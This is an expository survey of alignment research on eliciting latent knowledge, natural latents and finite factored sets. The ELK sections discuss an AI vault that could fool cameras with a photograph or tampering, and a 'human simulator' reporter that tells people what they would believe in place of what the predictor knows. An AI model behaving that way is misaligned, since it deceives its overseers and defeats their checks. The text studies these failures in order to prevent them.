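Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Unlike the diamond maximizer, it only has to keep one existing diamond in place. Its main component is a *predictor*, which uses camera images and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated one. The search may find actions that keep the diamond safe, or actions that put a picture of it in front of the camera, like the photograph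 over the vacuum cleaner's lens.

More cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough system might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues propose getting the information from the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts the video that follows complicated tampering, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow. In their terms, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, and getting it to report this is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They would train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

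For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the people each use a *Bayes net*, a network of linked variables like the one Arbital considered for the diamond maximizer. Let $s$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(s)$ the video it predicts, and $q$ the step from a person's picture of the situation to an answer. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

$$\text{direct translator: } q(\phi(s))\qquad\text{human simulator: } q(H(v(s)))$$

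The direct translator uses a map $\phi$ to restate the predictor's model of the situation in human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The map finds the diamond among the points and selects the matching value. De Blanc's $\phi$ likewise mapped the more accurate model back to the one in which the goal made sense.

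The human simulator uses only the video and the actions in $s$. It works out what a person would conclude from them, which is the step $H$. If the tampering would fool a person, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Training data alone may not favor the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. If every label is correct, both reporters match all of them, and more videos of the same type would not separate the two. The result then depends on which reporter the training procedure tends to find. If the labelers are fooled twice, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,998.

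### Harder training cases

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works no matter how the predictor reasons. They treat the search as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it fails.

The builder might have one person secretly operate the vault and label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would lose points, but one that used human concepts and checked all hundred weaknesses would not. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

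The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more physics. The breaker replies that the predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and that this may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. For example, an AI that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

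As a last resort, people could adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best and use it to label the videos. But that network might contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. The labelers would then face an ontological crisis of their own, because they could predict the video very well but could not tell whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people would recognize the right correspondence if they saw it, but they could not say how.

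The ELK report uses MIRI's term "ontology identification" for cases where a learned model reasons by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, "such that the key challenge is to figure out that correspondence". Learned models that themselves learn or plan would raise further difficulties. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification was half of what remained of the ELK problem or a twentieth of it.

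### Penalizing the human simulator

If the data can't distinguish the reporters, the training procedure could penalize a property that only the human simulator has. Penalizing length looks promising at first, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the AI's concepts to human ones.

The report tests this idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain changes in these totals by positing objects, such as an object of size five that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the pattern of cells behind each type of object. A pattern of five cells takes few bits, but an irregular object that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells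 could take a million. The human simulator needs only the rule for how the object behaves, such as "moves diagonally", which is just as short for a large object as for a small one. With large enough objects, a penalty on length would therefore favor the simulator.

Other penalties have similar weaknesses:

| Penalize reporters that | Why this might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
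|---|---|---|
| Use a lot of computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | In a network of $10^{13}$ variables, looking up an answer may cost more than imitating a person |
| Rely on late steps in the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | The predictor may establish that people will see nothing wrong before it establishes whether the theft takes place |
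| Work with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can give nonsense answers unless it recognizes that predictor |
| Give answers that don't fit together across cases | Honest answers about one world fit together | The simulator can work out which answers would look consistent to people |

For example, a robber might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will see a diamond, although it has not yet calculated whether the robber will take it. A reporter rewarded in training for answering early could then answer that the diamond is safe.

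None of the penalties works in every case, but Christiano and colleagues found no proof that the problem is unsolvable. In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC then held a competition for proposed solutions. In the first round of judging, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000.

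In a later discussion, one reader doubted that the worst case mattered, since machine learning has hardly been hindered by the proof that no learning method beats every other on all possible problems. The reply was that direct translation might appear by default, but that researchers had seen many learning systems generalize well and had no comparable evidence about translation. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2022. A few experiments in which the simulator failed to appear would not settle the matter, because the report is about predictors far more capable than people.

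### From designed models to learned ones

ARC called eliciting latent knowledge "closely related to ontology identification", and Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI's researchers with working on it long before they did. They describe most of the differences as differences in framing. One difference, that nobody designs the predictor's model, has large practical effects.

De Blanc could write out both of his models as matrices. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that designers could choose the type of world-model, and asked which types make it possible to find a goal's terms. In ELK, gradient descent produces whatever model predicts well, and Christiano and colleagues do not assume that it will resemble a world-model. This brings the problem closer to the systems people build, but it removes the structure that de Blanc's formula compared. Christiano and colleagues think a similar counterexample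 defeats de Blanc's method. They also admit that they can't specify exactly what the map $\phi$ should do or explain why such a map should exist, a question that later work on natural latents takes up.

In return, ELK has a narrower scope than Yudkowsky's diamond problem, which raised questions about carbon-14. ELK covers only plain questions whose answers would be clear to someone who understood the situation. Suppose an AI's model contains only fields that change constantly, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should normally answer yes. If someone has swapped the chair for a copy, the AI should not answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The goal is to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from any explanation in which someone arranged the appearance. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC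 again tried to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

Christiano and colleagues hope that plain questions are enough to define a goal. A person could ask about possible versions of themselves a day from now, learn that one of them missed a meal, and choose a different version to make later decisions. That version would choose its own successor, and the AI would act on its prediction of what the last person in the chain would want. Nobody would have to translate "good" into the AI's model. Mistakes could build up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues think people who grow and learn without AI run the same risk.

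The ELK report lists counterfactuals and "an adequate decision theory" among the topics it does not deal with, but counterfactuals return in an appendix. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Plain questions about any single day would reveal nothing wrong. The proposed safeguard compares this future with those in which the person saw other advertisements. In nearly all of those, the person doesn't care about paperclips. The AI must therefore work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be much harder when another agent makes the choice, and they could not tell whether existing work on counterfactuals would help. The report thus postpones part of MIRI's decision theory without showing that alignment can do without it.

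### Whether every concept has a true boundary

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), a response to ARC's request for feedback, argued that a fully automatic solution would be implausibly powerful. The post considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an *easy set* of cases that people can label without error. Given these labels and a suitable predictor, an automatic method must find a reporter that is both *conservative*, meaning it never answers yes when the true answer is no, and *helpful*, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

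Such a method could feed on its own results. Let $T$ be the set of cases whose true answer is yes, $B_n$ the cases already known to be in $T$, and $R_n$ the cases where the newest reporter answers yes. The reporter is conservative, so all its yes answers are correct and can serve as new labels:

$$B_{n+1}=B_n\cup R_n\subseteq T$$

Researchers could then train another predictor and find another reporter. If they can always find a predictor that allows further progress, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. The post does not prove that the process would reach that point. If 1,000 correct yes answers were missing, 1,000 rounds would be enough, but with infinitely many cases the process could gain one per round forever and never reach some of them.

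According to the post, this result is suspicious because people extend their concepts to new cases based on their purposes. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local license. The organizers could reasonably have put the pilot in either group, and they decided by considering what the distinction was for. A finite set of labels about ordinary pilots would not include that decision. The post concludes that automatic identification from such labels is probably impossible, but offers no formal proof.

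Several readers denied that a concept needs a true boundary covering every case. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" if a plan takes the diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule, and the system could then choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another reader objected that the post first excluded cases where the question has no clear meaning, then relied on them for its surprising conclusion. Without those cases, the final reporter answers only questions that already have answers, and if they are included, there was never much reason to expect a conservative and helpful reporter. This is a strong objection, particularly since ELK also excludes such cases.

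The reply was that recognizing an ambiguous case can require knowledge of people's values. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and an animal's body can generally use only one. Suppose an AI surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog can't live on any food on Earth, so it starves. The same change would do no harm to a diamond, and a system needs to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to tell which change matters. An owner who has never heard of left-handed molecules would not think to ask about them. The example is a weaker objection to ARC's proposal than to a reporter that answers a single question, because the owner could also ask whether the dog will be alive next month, which has a clear answer.

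Another reader thought the argument would be just as strong without the repeated training, using two settings in which the labels and everything else available to the reporter are the same but the correct answer to one new case differs. Two vault owners might give identical labels to videos of the same mined diamond, although only one would accept a perfect laboratory-made replacement. If someone makes that swap, a conservative reporter has to answer no when asked whether the diamond is still there, because yes would be wrong for one owner. De Blanc's corridor had a similar ambiguity, since a longer corridor and shorter steps produced the same matrices. But if a robber takes the diamond and hides the empty pedestal behind a convincing picture, both owners would call the diamond missing, so a reporter could correctly answer no for both.

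## Natural latents and guaranteed translation between models

The ELK report left open why a map from an AI's world-model to a person's should exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that such a map must exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

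In an ontological crisis, Alice's model would be the old one, in which the goal makes sense, and Bob's would be the new one. A function from Bob's latent variable to Alice's would play the same role as de Blanc's map $\phi$.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Alice and Bob both have to accept this division.

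A latent variable $L$ satisfies *mediation* if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid L)=P(X_1\mid L)\,P(X_2\mid L)$$

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. If the first hundred rolls include many sixes, we should expect more sixes in the next hundred. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next hundred from the first.

A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone determines it, so that $L=f(X_1)=g(X_2)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's color, which one can read off any small patch of the bicycle in a picture.

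A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to being one. Any region of moderate size gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chaotic collisions make the details of distant regions almost independent given the temperature. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, gives the example of a summary of everything dogs have in common, which would be a natural latent between individual dogs.

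Neither condition is enough alone. The complete state of one region of the gas is a mediator, because someone who knows that state can't learn anything more about the region by looking at a second one. But it isn't redundant, because the second region doesn't reveal it. A constant, such as the number seven, is redundant because it can be computed from anything, but it doesn't explain why the regions have similar temperatures.

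### Why the translation exists

Suppose Alice has a natural latent $L$, and Bob has any latent variable $M$ that mediates between the same two parts. The proof that $L$ is a function of $M$ takes four steps:

1. In Alice's model, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are always equal. Bob predicts the same observations, so they are always equal in his model too.
2. Fix a value $m$ of Bob's latent variable. Given $m$, the two parts are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are also independent.
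3. Let $p$ be the probability, given $m$, that $f(X_1)$ has some particular value $l$. Because the two functions always agree, $p$ is also the probability that $g(X_2)$ has this value, and the probability that both do. Independence then gives

$$p=P(f(X_1)=l,\;g(X_2)=l\mid m)=p\times p$$

4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. So once we know $m$, one value of $L$ is certain and the others are impossible.

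Bob's latent variable can contain much more than Alice's. If Alice's is the temperature of the gas and Bob's includes both the temperature and what the gas is made of, his still determines hers. If Bob's is also a natural latent, the proof works in both directions, so the two contain the same information under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent variable is a mediator and she wants a guarantee of translation whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$, since the complete state of one part always mediates. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. In this sense, the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee a translation.

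Readers of the paper pointed out that Alice's latent variable must be assumed to be a mediator. Otherwise a constant would pass the test, because it is a function of any variable. The converse also depends on allowing Bob to have strange models, such as one that accounts for a region of a gas by listing the position of every molecule in it, which explains very little. If we knew that Bob preferred simple models, other latent variables might also be safe to use, but Wentworth and Lorell don't study such restrictions.

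### Two batches of a thousand flips

Few real concepts satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem needs a version with errors. The *conditional entropy* $H(L\mid M)$ is the average uncertainty about $L$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $M$. It is zero if $M$ determines $L$, and one bit if $M$ leaves a fair coin flip undecided. The approximate theorem is

$$H(L\mid M)\le \epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

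where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the number of bits that the two parts still reveal about each other once we know $M$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $L$ that either part leaves.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. We can also justify the bound in words. Suppose we know $M$ and then learn $X_1$. At most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $L$ remain, so $H(L\mid M)$ is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ plus the information we gained about $L$ from $X_1$. That information is either information about $X_2$, which is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, or information about $L$ that $X_2$ doesn't provide, which is at most another $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits.

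In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the share of heads in a batch has a standard error of at most about 0.016, so both batches have the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half.

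Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. They leave halving this bound as an exercise, which is possible because the first batch determines its own majority without error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and someone who knew the bias could guess the majority correctly almost 99% of the time.

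A more precise concept translates less well. Suppose Carol instead records which tenth of the range the share of heads falls into. The batches might now disagree at any of nine boundaries, and the redundancy error rises to about 0.44 bits. The theorem then allows about 0.9 bits of uncertainty in a concept that contains only 3.3 bits.

### When the models predict different things

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every possible value of $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they can disagree about everything else. But an agent adopts a new model because it predicts something better than the old one did, so the theorem can apply only to observations that the old model already predicted correctly.

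Wentworth and Lorell recommend that scientists use it this way. If Newton's theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory explains every connection between those parts, then any concept that is a natural latent over them must have a counterpart in the later theory. However, relativity's predictions for slow objects only approximately match Newton's. Wentworth and Lorell's bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for this mismatch in predictions. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, they confirmed that approximate agreement isn't always enough.

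*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which someone sends a random million-bit message through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel transmits the message correctly. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the message itself is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the channel's input and output share almost no information, so an empty latent variable is just as natural. It would take only about 50 bits of evidence to bring either of them to the other's view, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits.

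A gap of 50 bits is small compared with the message, but Alice and Bob disagree almost completely about what will come out of the channel. Several commenters therefore doubted that this was a defect. One imagined two theories of how the brain works and a single experiment that decides between them. A short report of the result could and should change the concepts neuroscientists use. Another suggested that a realistic agent would use different latent variables for each hypothesis instead of looking for one latent variable over the mixture.

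These are good replies if the question is whether agents who see similar data will have similar concepts. They are less useful for an agent with a goal. If its goal is about the message and it learns that the channel is broken, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to what it wanted, and a very short piece of evidence could cause this.

Researchers have tried several repairs, one of which is to construct the latent variable by *resampling*, or redrawing each part at random from its distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A later addition to the post gives a general bound of this type, described there as "mediocre" because it gets weaker as the number of parts increases.

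A second repair is to test the concept while the agent is still undecided between models. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that if a latent variable is natural over a mixture of hypotheses, and stays natural when the hypotheses' weights change, then it is natural under each hypothesis separately. So if "clean kitchen" stays natural while the agent imagines moving its confidence from the room map to the cloud of points, the concept is natural in both models.

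*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) drops probabilities and measures the length of programs, as Solomonoff did. The mediator is a string that belongs to a shortest joint description of all the data, and the redundant latent is a string that can begin a shortest description of each piece of data separately. The theorem is that a very short program can compute the redundant string from the mediator. The agents need the same data but don't need to agree on any predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell consider this version robust, unlike the probabilistic one. One reader noted that the post gave no rigorous example of such a latent. No program can compute the shortest description of arbitrary data, so this version is also further from anything an agent could use.

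The original proof also works without complete agreement. It uses that assumption only in its first step, to establish that Bob expects $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ to match. Suppose Bob believes that Carol's coin came from a factory that makes only two kinds, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. His probabilities for the flips are very different from Alice's. But he expects the two batches to have the same majority, so the rest of the proof holds in his model, and the kind of coin determines the majority almost perfectly. When Alice's concept is a definite calculation from the observations, we therefore only need to check whether both parts are still likely to give the same answer under the new model. Bob's model of the broken channel fails this check, because he expects the output to differ from the message.

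### Miasma, stoves and photographs

The example of the townspeople who explained influenza by miasma shows how the theorem can help translate a goal between models. They and the AI agreed on how often guests fall ill together but disagreed about the cause. Suppose 200 guests attend each party, and let the two parts be the first hundred guests and the second hundred. About 60 in each hundred fall ill if the hidden cause is present, and about two if it isn't, so an observer can tell from either group whether the cause was present, with almost no chance of error. Miasma is a natural latent in the townspeople's model, and the presence of an infected guest is a natural latent in the AI's. Each determines the other, so the townspeople's wish for rooms without miasma translates into a wish for rooms without an infected guest.

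With only two guests, the guarantee no longer holds. Seeing one guest ill still leaves a nearly one in four chance that there was no miasma, so neither part determines the latent variable. Influenza is unchanged, but the parts are now too small to reveal the cause.

The theorem matches concepts by the pattern they explain. A latent variable defined this way would classify a party with a poisoner as one with miasma, which is the answer Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid. No theorem about predictions can settle which answer the townspeople would accept, because that depends on what they care about.

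Many goals also concern things that no two parts reveal. For example, if no camera image shows the floor under the stove, the floor's cleanliness is not redundant between images. One participant in the discussion of the paper said more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

The same participant saw a promising use in cases where the conditions hold. People and an AI could first agree on their predictions for future observations. The AI would then make the observations, and people could work out the value of their own concept from the AI's latent variable without seeing what it saw. This would partly solve ELK. The reply was that the theorem's sensitivity to disagreement would probably cause problems for this kind of updating.

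The choice of parts determines whether the translation helps against a photograph taped over the lens. If the parts are two camera images, redundancy means that one can compute the concept from either image alone, so convincing pictures in front of both cameras would count as a clean floor. The mathematics doesn't require the parts to be sensor readings, and in the gas example they are the detailed states of two regions. But Alice and Bob must then both describe the world in terms of those regions and their states, so they already share part of an ontology. The theorem can translate "temperature" between two models if both contain the gas's detailed states, but it doesn't help an agent whose old model was about atoms and whose new one contains only quantum fields, unless the two models share a more basic description.

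The theorem also does not include actions. A robot that heats one corner of a container gives its regions different temperatures, so temperature stops being redundant across them just when the robot acts on it. Wentworth's earlier work on causal abstraction examined whether a summary can still be used to answer questions about interventions, and a commenter on the channel example suggested measuring the difference between two models by comparing the plans they lead to. The translation theorem addresses neither of these, nor anything that MIRI studied under decision theory.

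### Concepts with noise in them

In earlier posts, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which required only that once one part was known, the other gave no further information about the latent variable. This allows a latent variable to include irrelevant randomness, such as the temperature of a gas together with the result of Alice's private coin flip. Bob can't reproduce her flip, so *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024) could guarantee a translation only up to independent noise.

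The 2025 paper's definition excludes noise, which raises the question of whether a noiseless natural latent exists wherever a noisy one does. In the exact case it does, because one can drop the noise. In April 2025 the two offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and in August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof used resampling to turn a noisy latent into a better behaved one with only slightly larger errors.

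That step was wrong. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the step's error grows without limit, although numerical tests still suggested that the conclusion was true. A new proof appeared in August 2026 in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. A commenter on that post explained why a stronger result fails. A noisy latent can be a random choice between two summaries, one detailed and one crude, which gives a trade-off between mediation and redundancy that no single summary matches. The noiseless latent's redundancy error can be any number of times larger than the noisy one's if it must mediate exactly as well, but the ratio has a limit if it may mediate slightly worse.

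The error in the first proof affected how widely the translation theorem applies, since noisy latents are easier to look for in data. The theorem itself was unaffected because it assumes a noiseless latent.

### How precise a shared concept can be

Two posts from 2026 relate natural latents to older results in information theory. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* compares three measures of what two observers have in common. In 1973 Gács and Körner defined one as the most information that both observers can compute with certainty, each from their own observation. In 1975 Wyner defined another as the least information a latent variable needs to explain the whole connection between the observations. Mutual information, the number of bits that one observation reveals about the other, always lies between these two. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

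A small amount of noise is enough to separate them. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin and Bob sees the same coin, except that his view is wrong 10% of the time:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| What both can compute with certainty | 0 |
| What one view reveals about the other | 0.531 |
| What it takes to explain the connection | 0.873 |

Every combination of views is possible here, so only a constant is exactly redundant. Replacing Bob's view with an unrelated coin flip just 1% of the time lowers the first measure from one bit to zero, but lowers mutual information only to 0.955 bits. Exact natural latents are therefore rare, and the approximate theorem is the one that matters in practice.

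*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives a rule for the errors. It uses the weaker form of redundancy, so each redundancy error is what one part still reveals about the latent variable to someone who knows the other part. For any latent variable and any probabilities,

$$r_1+r_2=I(L;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+\epsilon_{\text{med}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the redundancy errors and $I$ is mutual information. In the coin example, Wyner's latent explains everything, so its mediation error is zero. The redundancy errors must then add up to $0.873-0.531=0.342$ bits, or about 0.17 bits for each observer.

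This result complicates one of Wentworth and Lorell's own examples, in which they expected the bias of a die to be a good approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Doubling the data halves the variance of an estimate, which adds half a bit of information however much data there was before. If Carol's batches contain 1,000 flips each, one batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and the other adds half a bit. With a million flips in each batch, one provides about 9.4 bits and the other still adds half a bit. The error becomes a smaller share of the total information but never approaches zero. Carol avoids the problem by asking only about the majority, a much cruder concept than the bias.

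For two quantities with a joint bell-shaped distribution and correlation $\rho$, the post gives the whole trade-off. If the latent variable leaves a correlation of $s$ unexplained, the larger redundancy error is at least

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+s}$$

With a correlation of $\rho=0.8$, the two quantities share 0.74 bits. A latent variable that explains all of this has a redundancy error of 0.42 bits for each observer, but leaving 0.05 bits unexplained reduces that error to 0.26 bits. When the correlation is close to 1, no latent variable keeps both the unexplained information and the redundancy error below about a fifth of a bit. So if a person and an AI see the world through noisy and slightly different sensors, neither can fully recover any concept they share from their own observations. Whether the missing information matters depends on the concept. Missing half a bit about the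 exact bias of a coin is harmless, but that could be most of the information about whether the diamond is still in the vault.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem assumes that natural latents exist and that agents use variables that mediate. Whether our world meets these conditions is an empirical question, and Wentworth's answer is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page divides it into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same concepts.

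Wentworth argues in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must be true fairly often, or science would not work the way it does. He and Lorell also argue that because a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, it must already have narrowed down what the word might refer to. They add that neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and that different networks tend to develop similar internal representations.

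Training data could also explain the evidence from neural networks. Developers train nearly all of them on text, photographs and code that people produced, at the scale people live at, so the networks might have human concepts because they learned from humans. A system trained on the raw output of a chemical plant, for example, would be a better test of whether different minds converge.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the program in *Natural Abstractions*, two years before the translation theorem. They separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. They wrote formal proofs of several results that Wentworth had only sketched, and criticized the program's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They argued that several key claims had no theoretical support and that the results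 didn't cover how a mind represents an abstraction internally. They also weren't convinced that this kind of theory was a good way to find out whether minds learn similar abstractions.

Wentworth largely accepted the point about missing support. He had assumed that a constraint linking distant parts of a system would usually be a small summary, as is common in physics, but he agreed that this may not be true in general. The channel example is a counterexample, since Alice's natural latent there is a message of a million bits. The first half of the hypothesis therefore needs evidence about our world, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a natural latent.

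The 2025 paper answers part of the review by proving exactly when a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be learned from either part alone, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but a mind could still store the same information in a form that nobody can find, as the review warned. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

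A reader of the paper asked how it might lead to safer AI. The reply was that anyone who tried to apply the results directly to language models was "probably very deeply confused", and that the plan was to complete a theory of agency first. The 2026 work on errors suggests a test that could be run sooner. It predicts that as two observers' views overlap less, the concepts they share lose whole features one at a time instead of gradually becoming vaguer. Researchers could look for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

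## Later work by MIRI researchers on the structure of world-models

From 2020 on, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Sam Eisenstat, all researchers in or around MIRI, each developed theories of how a world-model divides the world into parts. In Garrabrant's and Kosoy's theories, the same mathematics also describes actions and counterfactuals, whereas Wentworth had argued in 2019 that decision theory should wait for a theory of abstraction.

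### Cartesian frames

MIRI's survey of embedded agency had criticized theories that place the agent outside its world. Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which he first published as a series of posts in 2020, keeps a boundary between agent and environment but allows many ways of drawing it. A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair:

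$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad a\cdot e\in W$$

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present this as a general form of the decision matrix. For example, the robot vacuum cleaner can head for the kitchen or the bedroom, and its owner may have left the kitchen door open or shut:

| | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | Kitchen clean | Nothing clean |
| Go to the bedroom | Bedroom clean | Bedroom clean |

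Here the robot is the agent and the owner is part of the environment. Swapping the rows and columns gives another frame over the same worlds, in which the owner is the agent and the robot is part of the environment. A further frame treats the robot and owner as a single agent with four options, and the robot is a *subagent* of that agent. Garrabrant and colleagues also apply this relation to commitments, treating an agent that has bound itself to a plan as a subagent of its earlier self, which had more options.

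The only constraint on the boundary is that every option must lead to a possible world in every state of the environment. Suppose $W$ contains only worlds in which two copies of a program make the same move. Then no frame can put one copy in the agent and the other in the environment and let each cooperate or defect, because two of the four combinations have no world. A frame that treats both copies as one agent avoids this problem. Wentworth reached the same boundary in 2020 by arguing from the copies' shared code. In a frame, however, the boundary depends on which worlds $W$ contains, and adding worlds in which the copies make different moves would make it possible to separate them.

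Frames can also describe the same choice in more or less detail. A function $p$ sends each detailed world to a coarser one, for instance by discarding the color of someone's socks and keeping what they had for lunch. If the robot can clean the kitchen clockwise or counterclockwise, a detailed frame has a row for each route. Once $p$ discards the route, the two rows are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues count them as the same act. They connect this to the statistician Leonard Savage's question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified model is also the best in a more detailed one.

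Like de Blanc's $\phi$, $p$ maps detailed descriptions to coarse ones. Finding such a map was de Blanc's whole problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues take $p$ as given. They wrote the paper for philosophers, and its introduction is about acts, group rationality and Savage's problem, not ontological crises. The paper belongs mainly to decision theory, although its theory starts one step before the usual question of which act is best.

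### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, wrote that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time. His next theory starts from a more basic question, how to divide a set of worlds into variables, and derives time from the answer. Judea Pearl's methods can infer causes from statistics, but someone first has to supply the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason carefully from the wrong variables. Garrabrant counted 1,681 ways to factor a set of eight states like the vacuum cleaner's, and its room map is one of them.

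A *partition* sorts the elements of a set into groups that don't overlap. A *factorization* is a collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one element in common. Suppose a screen shows a 0 or a 1, colored blue or green. There are three ways to sort these four worlds into pairs:

| Partition | One group | The other group |
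|---|---|---|
| Color | Blue 0, blue 1 | Green 0, green 1 |
| Number | Blue 0, green 0 | Blue 1, green 1 |
| "Bleen" or "grue" | Blue 0, green 1 (bleen) | Green 0, blue 1 (grue) |

Words like "grue" come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any two of the partitions form a factorization, since "blue and grue", for example, picks out only the blue 1. The only other factorization puts each world in its own group.

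The *history* of a partition $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out which group of $X$ a world belongs to. Garrabrant defines independence and time from histories:

$$X\perp Y\iff h(X)\cap h(Y)=\varnothing,\qquad X\le Y\iff h(X)\subseteq h(Y)$$

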